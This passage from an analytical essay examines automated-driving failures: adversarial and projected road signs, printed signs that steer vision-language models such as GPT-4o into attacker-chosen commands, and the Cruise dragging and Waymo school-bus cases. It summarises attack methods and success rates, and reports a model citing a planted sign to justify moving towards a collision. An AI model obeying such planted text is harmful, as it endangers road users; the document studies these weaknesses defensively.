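Cropping matters because a car's software, called a detector, has to find the sign in a street scene before it can identify it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed small altered stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign. With one kind of alteration, a detector found the altered signs 45% as often as unaltered ones from the shorter distance and 96% as often from the longer one, where the fine pattern was no longer visible.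 Changing the angle can disrupt a pattern in a similar way. But a coarser pattern, designed against a classifier, worked better from farther away. The detector also performed poorly on unaltered signs, finding only 28% of them at 1.5 metres.

The same group then ran two standard detectors on the Eykholt team's own photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). The researchers suggested that the altered pattern may fail because a detector never draws its box around a sign in exactly the same place twice, so the pattern shifts within the box. They saw no evidence that anyone could make a physical object that fooled a detector.

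Within about two months, three of the four early critics had made adversarial examples that fooled both of the standard detectors, though they needed large alterations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). The difficulty the critics had found was real, but it could be overcome. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car in real driving.

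### Thirty attempts on four commercial cars

A single test car might be unusually easy to fool, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' sign readers using three published methods, including Eykholt's. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns against publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

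Of 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign, 28 had no effect. The other two, one of which used Eykholt's method, hid the stop sign from the same car model in all three runs of each. Every attempt against that model's speed limit function failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for patterns transferred from one system to another. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers their findings and did not publish which model was which.

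They attribute much of the gap to sign memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Once such a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the spot, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent the car from detecting it throughout the approach.

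Suppose that a car's approach to a sign consists of five stretches and that an alteration has an even chance of working in each. The chance that it hides a real sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A fake sign has to register only once, which has about a 97% chance of happening. Sign memory thus protects a car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. Using this reasoning, Wang and colleagues calculated that an attack with Eykholt's method that hid a stop sign from a detector in 57% of frames would succeed only 6.6% of the time against a car with sign memory.

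The calculation treats the stretches as independent, which probably makes hiding a sign look harder than it is, because a pattern that fools the software at 20 metres is more likely than average to fool it at 15 metres too. Memory can't be the whole explanation either, since the car without memory also resisted all six patterns the team tried on it.

These are still the best results on real products, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a few stickers will stop any car from recognising a sign. The team ran the tests on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph, with three runs per combination. They did not test fake signs on the cars, or alterations that turn one sign into another, as Eykholt's stickers had done.

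Better training may help too. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put printed patches on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same designs did so in 12 of 16 when trained with a new method. The sample was small, and the attackers had not adapted their patches to the new training. Yan and Yin (2025) review a decade of attacks and defences in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* and still describe the weakness as a huge risk for automated driving.

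### Projected pedestrians and signs in advertisements

An ordinary image of an object, with no subtle pattern, can make a driving system react as if the object were there. For *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630, a driver assistance system, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's hardware. When they projected the image of a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked for it. When they inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road and the Mobileye gave the driver a false notification. An earlier version of the paper reported that such images could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

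The software had classified these images quite accurately, since the projection did look like a pedestrian, but it did not detect that the pedestrian was only a picture. In remarks published by Power Systems Design, Nassi called this a fundamental flaw in detectors, which had not been trained to tell real objects from fake ones. The team then built a camera-only check in which four small neural networks assessed an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth. It caught 99.4% of the phantoms in their tests and raised no false alarms. Lidar offers another check, because a pedestrian projected onto tarmac has no height.

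Whether a human driver would react the same way depends on the phantom. Many attentive people would brake, rightly, for a convincing figure on a dark road. But an attentive person who noticed a stop sign flash up in a billboard advertisement would know that it did not apply to the road, so stopping for it is an error that attentive drivers would not make.

### Signs that a vision-language model obeys

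Vision-language models can read, which helps with signs such as a handwritten detour notice. It also lets a stranger put an instruction in front of the car, so the model has to distinguish text that governs the road from text that is merely in view.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. They used an optimisation program to design signs with false instructions and measured how often a model issued the command the attacker wanted. One test used street images that had not been used to design the signs. In another, a small robotic car faced an obstacle and should have stopped, but a printed sign told it to go on.

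| Test | Model | Attacker's command without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Street images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

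InternVL2.5 followed the signs less often, perhaps because it was worse at reading. It made so many errors even without a sign that its result on street images is hard to interpret. GPT-4o's explanations are more troubling than its percentages. In one case, it generated a warning that the robotic car might collide if it moved forward, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

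A rule to ignore all text would not work. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited pictures of real streets and told a model to drive ahead. In one picture it turned right because of an instruction on a billboard, and in another it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. It should have ignored the billboard but obeyed the sign. These are single examples, so they don't provide an error rate.

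Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *SceneTAP* (2024) found that misleading text placed naturally in a scene raised openly available models' average error on questions about images from 26.0% to 56.6%. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested twelve models for use in wearable devices, including some much newer than GPT-4o, and concluded that they still struggled to separate text in the surroundings from what the user wanted.

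Unlike those models, Nvidia's Alpamayo models were built for driving. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested them by corrupting their text instructions with errors such as scrambled words or odd capital letters. In simulation, this pushed the car measurably off course in up to 72% of runs and led to more collisions. Simple filtering of the text removed much of the problem. The models also write out their reasoning, but changes in the reasoning matched changes in the path only weakly, so anyone who monitored the reasoning alone could miss a dangerous manoeuvre. Because the attacks left the camera images unchanged, the results give little indication of how Alpamayo would respond to a misleading sign in the street.

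### Whether anyone has been hurt, and whether people are any harder to fool

The experiments do not show that such an attack has ever injured a road user. In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues wrote in an abstract carried by IACR (2020), an association of cryptology researchers, that no attack of this kind had yet been encountered outside experiments. They thought the risk of being caught had deterred attackers, and that projecting from a drone or hacking a billboard would reduce it. Their statement is nearly seven years old, so it can't rule out later cases. An attack might also go unrecognised because a projection leaves nothing at the scene, although the car's own recordings could reveal it.

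Someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler methods than fooling an automated car, and these also work on human drivers. Stealing a stop sign endangers every driver who does not know the junction, and a false detour sign can send attentive drivers the wrong way. This is a good reason not to treat altered signs as a uniquely serious danger, and it may partly explain why real attacks have been hard to find.

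People can still read an altered sign, unlike a stolen one. With driver assistance, the person at the wheel can notice the car's mistake and stop. A robotaxi has nobody to do that, and other drivers have little reason to report what looks to them like a stop sign with some graffiti on it. A company that keeps detailed maps of its service area could compare the sign with the map, which would catch a hidden stop sign more easily than a new temporary one.

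Tests have only partly settled whether one altered object would mislead every car with the same software. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, both successful patterns worked in every run, so other cars of that model would presumably make the same error in similar light and at a similar speed. But the team tested only one speed, and in ordinary traffic some cars would approach from an angle or distance at which the pattern failed. The same stop-sign patterns had no effect on the other car that could read stop signs. Differences between manufacturers therefore give traffic as a whole some protection that a single company's fleet lacks. That protection would shrink if several manufacturers built their driving software on the same vision-language model. The signs that Burbano and colleagues designed worked on GPT-4o about as often in new street scenes as in those used to design them.

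## A car that dragged a pedestrian after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Nobody had tampered with the road or the robotaxi. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told its regulators. Cruise published both reviews in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

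### The collision

The Cruise car, with nobody in it, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed face down in front of the Cruise car.

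Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planning software only checked whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It still detected something in the road ahead, and the car began to steer right and brake a quarter of a second before it hit her. It struck her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7.7 mph.

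### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed.

The software worked out where the impact had occurred from its record of nearby objects a moment earlier. At that point the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder manoeuvre called an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

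The error that mattered at this point was the software's placing the impact at the side of the car. Its failure to recognise her as a person made no difference, because the rule treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian. Even with the location wrong, the car should probably have stayed still, since it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not accept the car's position as a stopping place and drove on to find one. The recall filing describes the side-impact error but does not mention the map error.

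The car had several signs that something was wrong:

| Seconds after impact | Evidence | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lidar detects only a raised leg | Classifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her; anti-lock brakes activate | Does not revise the classification |
| 0 to 8.8 | Left side camera films her feet and lower legs | Detects the legs briefly but does not classify or track them |
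| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion; traction control activates | Continues to pull over |
| 5.8 | Left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | Enters a state meant for malfunctions and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest | None |

The car therefore stopped because of an apparent fault in its own system, and the software never registered that she was there. Without that apparent fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the map error, the system seems to have worked as Cruise designed it.

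### When pulling over is the wrong response

Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the engineering definition requires only a stable, stopped state, not the lowest available risk. He suspects that criticism over blocked streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars move promptly, though the published reviews do not establish this.

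Cruise's rule was weak because it relied on perception when perception was least dependable. A collision can put a person too close to the car for its sensors, damage the sensors, or leave objects where the software does not expect them. The rule depended on the woman's location, which the software estimated from a poor track of one leg. Nothing in the published account suggests that the software treated this estimate as doubtful. As in Tempe, the software had also lost relevant history. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her, and a person who disappears right in front of a car, just before the car hits something, is probably still very near it.

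Pulling over when the car should wait can also do far more harm than waiting when it should pull over. Suppose that pulling over is right after 99 out of 100 apparent side impacts and prevents a minute of blocked traffic each time. It would still be a bad rule if the hundredth car had someone underneath it, particularly if a short wait could show whether anyone was there. The Cruise car asked for help but did not wait for an answer before pulling over. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

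Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a crash until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath. That seems right for low-speed streets. Waiting would have added little danger on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but a stationary car on a freeway is in much more danger from the traffic behind, so the same pause could be the worse choice there. The rule is also hard to follow with sensors that cannot see under the car. In this crash, the side camera would have been enough if the software had been able to recognise the pedestrian's legs sticking out from under the car.

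Cruise employees called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence may well be very rare, but a car knocking a pedestrian into the next lane is easy to foresee. A rule for what to do after a collision also has to cover collisions nobody predicted in detail.

### What an attentive driver would have suspected

A human driver might have done much of what the automated car did before the dragging. The Nissan's driver also accelerated towards a woman in a crosswalk, although California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians there. Many attentive drivers would not have expected the Nissan to hit her or knock her into their path.

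Exponent estimates that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concludes that a reasonable person would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But a rough calculation from Exponent's own speeds and distances suggests that a driver who responded within a little over 2 seconds of the Nissan's impact, and braked as hard as the car could, would just have stopped in time. Most drivers in Exponent's range would still have hit her, though many at a lower speed.

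The review is less convincing about the machine. Its summary says that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Yet the review also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented any contact. The software sent its command about half a second later. That was faster than a person could have reacted, but too late to avoid hitting her, even though fast reactions are supposed to be a machine's advantage.

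The Cruise car drove on because its software wrongly placed the pedestrian beside it, a cause with no human counterpart. Human drivers do drag people under their cars, but for other reasons. Some are fleeing, some panic and press the wrong pedal, and some, especially in large vehicles, do not know that anyone is there. An attentive, sober driver in the Cruise car's position would have seen a person fall onto the road directly ahead and felt a wheel go over something. That driver might not have known exactly where she was, but not knowing would have been a good reason to stay put and get out to look. Exponent agrees that an alert driver would not have continued without investigating. A driver might conceivably have moved the car in a misguided attempt to free her, but that decision would have taken her into account.

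### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed its regulators later that day. In a meeting to prepare for the first federal briefing, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue". Cruise still planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions, without pointing out the dragging.

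At the briefing for NHTSA, the internet connection faltered. At least two people there recalled that the presenter also paused the video after the first impact and never resumed it. NHTSA received the complete video a few hours later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered the full video playing, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not determine whether it had. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video that afternoon over a working connection. They noticed the second movement and asked whether the woman was underneath, but they had no power over Cruise's permits.

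Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the agency's rules require a description of events after a crash as well as the crash itself. A paralegal had prepared the reports with little supervision. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, hours after its communications staff knew that it had moved again.

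Quinn Emanuel attributed all this to poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. That finding deserves some caution, because Cruise commissioned the review and the lawyers interviewed no regulators. The lawyers heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV failed to notice the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

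### Suspension, recall and the end of the service

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October because the cars' behaviour around pedestrians was dangerous and Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operation everywhere, and on 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 systems. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the fault may have been in the fleet for two years before this crash exposed it.

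In the recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, that would have meant one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

Cruise reported that its updated collision software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned. The fleet never returned to public service, so Cruise never tested the update in the conditions that had exposed the fault. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian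 Dragging Mishap*, cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

### Faults that only the operator can see

Photographs from the scene showed a woman trapped under a car, and most people assumed that it had simply run her over. A contractor working for Cruise saw a trail of blood, which suggested that the car had dragged her. But no one could have learned by looking at the street that the software had recorded a side impact, that the map was wrong or that a camera had filmed her legs throughout. With a human driver, investigators can question the driver and other witnesses about what the driver saw. In this case the equivalent evidence was in Cruise's data, and outsiders depended on the company to produce and explain it.

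A regulator may also not know what to ask for. The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another agency, and on 10 October it requested footage from nine cameras, from a minute before the collision until the police told remote staff to disable the car. Cruise first showed the DMV a six-camera version that left out the clearest views of the movement, and handed over the original 45-second video only when officials insisted.

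Koopman argues that the lack of disclosure did Cruise far more damage than the crash, which ought to encourage other companies to be open. But that incentive is limited, because a company suffers for an omission only if someone discovers it. Cruise's omission was discovered in large part because a video played properly in one of several meetings. It would be better to require the operator to send the complete recording automatically after any injury, along with the software's log of what it detected and why the car moved. The log matters because even a perfect video would not have revealed the map error. In January 2024, as part of a proposed settlement with the Public Utilities Commission, Cruise offered to report more data about collisions and about cars entering a minimal risk condition.

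Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, criticises the heavy redaction of Exponent's analysis. The redacted parts include most of the detail on how the software matched types of collision to responses, which another developer would need in order to check whether its own cars could make the same mistake. The commentary also objects to talk of Cruise "restoring" trust, since being trusted is different from being trustworthy.

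## A software update that made cars pass stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas, and the violations continued after the company installed a fix. When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its left side. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions must stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. Many of the buses carried cameras, so outsiders could see far more of these violations than of the Cruise crash.

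One of the first known cases was in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report.

### Why cars that had stopped drove on

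Waymo explained the failure in a recall report published by NHTSA. Its software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. They help when, for example, a robotaxi is in the way of a city bus that needs to swing wide round a corner. The software already had these features before the release of 20 August 2025, which introduced a new way of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and should drive on.

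Waymo has not published the predictions, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the software estimates the chance that a bus driver wants to move but can't, and the car clears the way when the estimate exceeds 50%. If the old method gave 20% for a bus with children boarding and the new one gives 60%, a car that used to wait will now go, even though nobody changed the rule about clearing the way.

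Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus won't move until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals, so a waiting car has no reason to make room for it. Waymo's fix follows the same logic, and the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Koopman also doubts that Waymo's explanation covers all the violations, because many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or slow down. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. The fault that Waymo described fits cars that stopped and then drove on better than it fits cars that did not slow down, so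 the cars probably had at least one other fault.

### From release to recall

Waymo installed the new release in most of its fleet in mid-September. The first event it later attributed to the fault occurred on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta case. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule, which Waymo installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its report to NHTSA lists 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

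A rise in the rate implies that the cars were already passing some school buses before the update. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* counts violations in Austin starting in the first week of classes in August, before most cars had the update. The update therefore seems to have made an existing weakness much worse.

Koopman believes that Waymo acted only once public pressure began. The dates are inconclusive. Waymo detected the 22 September event through its own monitoring, though the police issued no citation, but it approved the hotfix 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation. Austin's school district discovered the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its camera footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, so a district without cameras might never have known.

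Waymo did not at first treat the fix as a recall. On 24 November, a week after every car had the new software, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one.

### The request to stop driving at school times

By 20 November, the Austin district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about one and a half a week. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025) wrote that five of these came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars may have had the old software. The five violations are therefore better evidence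 that Waymo reassured the district too early than that the fix failed.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, told WSMV that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

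Waymo had some grounds for refusing. The requested hours totalled more than eight a day and included both rush hours, and many of its passengers would presumably have travelled instead in cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Waymo pointed out that its cars injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers, and that they could still detect and avoid a child while passing a bus. But the pedestrian figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and the district was asking about one situation where the cars were known to be at fault.

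Waymo also had less disruptive options than eight hours without service. Koopman suggests excluding stopped school buses from the cars' operating conditions until Waymo could show that the cars handled them properly. Waymo could have routed its cars away from bus stops at the scheduled times, which school districts publish, or had the cars treat every stopped school bus as if children were boarding. The second rule would have caused little more than some unnecessary waits behind empty buses, though it would have helped only where the software recognised the bus. Waymo owned all the cars and could have imposed such limits in October, before it had a fix.

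### Violations after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed an Austin bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by mid-December school officials had counted at least three violations since the fix was complete.

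Early that month, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. In a statement that Koopman quotes, the company said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This might help the software recognise a bus's signals, but a car park has no side streets or passing traffic, which may affect whether the software determines that a car is in the way. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

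By the middle of January, the district had counted 24 violations, five more than eight weeks earlier. Only about five of those weeks were school weeks, so the rate had fallen from one and a half a week to about one. Waymo had meanwhile expanded its service area in Austin, so the rate per mile may have fallen further. The numbers are too small to support much beyond the conclusion that the violations had not stopped.

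One of the January cases had a different cause from the fault in the recall. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January, Education Week (2026) reported, and published preliminary findings in March. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The bus had stopped for students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus while the car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it.

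The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But on this account, the car stopped, waited and asked for help, and a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. Even if the November fix worked as Waymo intended, the car would still have passed the bus. NHTSA seems to have suspected a weakness in remote assistance. Its information request of 3 December asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed (NHTSA, 2025). A more cautious design would keep the car waiting if either the software or the agent had reason to think that the signals were on. This would sometimes delay traffic needlessly, but a wrong "No" from one agent would be less likely to send a car past a bus.

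### What NHTSA's recall query establishes

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether a company's remedy was adequate, and it can then demand a new or wider recall. In a document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" occurred after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also try to find out what caused the later incidents.

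"A majority" could mislead, because the periods before and after the fix differ in length. Austin's schools had been open for about three months when Waymo completed the fix, and most of the school year remained. More than half of the violations could therefore have come after the fix even if the rate had fallen considerably. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. The statement does show that the fix did not end the problem.

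Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. If that is right, it is encouraging, since the period includes the end of one school year and the start of another. But citations are an incomplete measure, because they depend largely on whether the bus has a camera. The first event that Waymo attributed to the fault did not lead to a citation. If the software has improved, Waymo also needed more than the fix in the recall, and about four months longer than it had first suggested.

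### How an update can take away an ability

A software regression often comes from the interaction of two components that each work correctly on their own. Here the developers had changed the prediction method, perhaps for the better in most traffic, but had not changed the feature for clearing the way. A test of the new method would check whether its forecasts were accurate, and the feature would still pass its old tests if they used forecasts from the old method. The fault appears only when the feature acts on the new forecasts near a stopped school bus.

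Average scores can hide such a fault even when the test data contain it. For example, an update might halve the rate of wrong forecasts across all traffic, from 2% to 1%, but raise it around stopped school buses from 1% to 50%. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, those errors add only about 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate, so the developers see a large improvement.

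Trying out a release on a few cars may not reveal the fault either. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, they drove roughly 18 million miles from mid-September to 17 November, so the 12 citations work out to one every 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had given the release to a twentieth of its fleet for four weeks, those cars would have driven 400,000 miles, and the chance of even one citation would have been a little under one in four. Waymo's monitoring can also catch violations that nobody cites, so its real chance of finding the fault was better than this. The time of year may also have mattered, because Waymo presumably tested an August release over the summer, when few school buses are running.

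Engineers guard against regressions by running every new release through a set of important situations. Waymo very likely included stopped school buses in its set, but it has not described how it tested them. The cars often stopped correctly and then wrongly drove on several seconds later, so a test that ended once the car was stationary would have missed the fault. Continuing the test until the bus drove off would have given it a better chance of catching the fault, if it also reproduced the conditions that led the software to classify the car as being in the way.

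Koopman argues that the school bus violations amount to a collapse of Waymo's case for its safety. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the summer of 2025, but mostly with earlier versions of the software. He is right that, as with Cruise's bus collision, miles driven before the faulty release are no evidence about the fault. But "collapse" goes too far, because an update to one part of the software leaves many others unchanged, and no car hit anyone in the violations that led to the recall. Koopman also guesses that Waymo's move towards end-to-end machine learning was to blame. This is unconfirmed, as Waymo mentioned only a change in how the software predicts intentions.

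Waymo's release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, but a company could choose to update every car in a single night. Fast repairs are one argument for releasing such systems early, but a developer may find a new fault harder to contain in customers' cars than in its own.

### How often people pass stopped school buses

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Before Austin's school district put cameras on its 519 buses in 2024, it recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, and it now records a little over 7,000, Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News. That is 13 or 14 a year for each bus. In the 12 January case the NTSB described, five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the bus.

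Koopman compares the two groups by vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations amount to a rate of 12%, against roughly 1% for other drivers in the area. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its cars spend far more time on the road. NHTSA estimates that Waymo has 2,000 vehicles that together drive two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each, about four times as far as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage reduces Waymo's rate from twelve times that of other drivers to about three times. But Waymo's violations occurred over five months, and if the other drivers' 7,000 occurred over a whole year, Waymo's rate is closer to six or seven times theirs. On these rough figures, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses several times as often per mile as human drivers did.

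A proper comparison would count violations per stopped school bus encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the company left those rates out of its filing.

Koopman also reports that about 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in Austin in the first semester did not receive a second, and concludes that people are easier to train than robotaxis. The 98% is poor evidence for this. If only about 1% of drivers get a ticket, nearly all ticketed drivers would avoid a second by chance, even if the fine had not changed how they drove. Austin's yearly total fell by roughly a third after the cameras arrived, which is better evidence that people respond to fines.

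Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but largely for different reasons. They don't notice the bus, are in a hurry, or don't know that the law applies to oncoming traffic. An attentive driver might occasionally creep forward to make room for a large vehicle, but one who knows what the flashing lights mean has no reason to think that the bus is trying to get by. The fault in Waymo's recall therefore has little or no human counterpart. The remote agent's wrong answer is harder to classify, because misreading a picture is an ordinary human mistake, but a driver at the scene does not need to ask someone in another state whether the lights are flashing.

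The sudden rise also has no counterpart among human drivers. Austin's 7,000 violations a year come from thousands of people with their own habits and lapses, whereas Waymo's rate rose in both Austin and Atlanta within weeks of one software release.

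## Closed freeways, floods and a power cut: the same error in many cars at once

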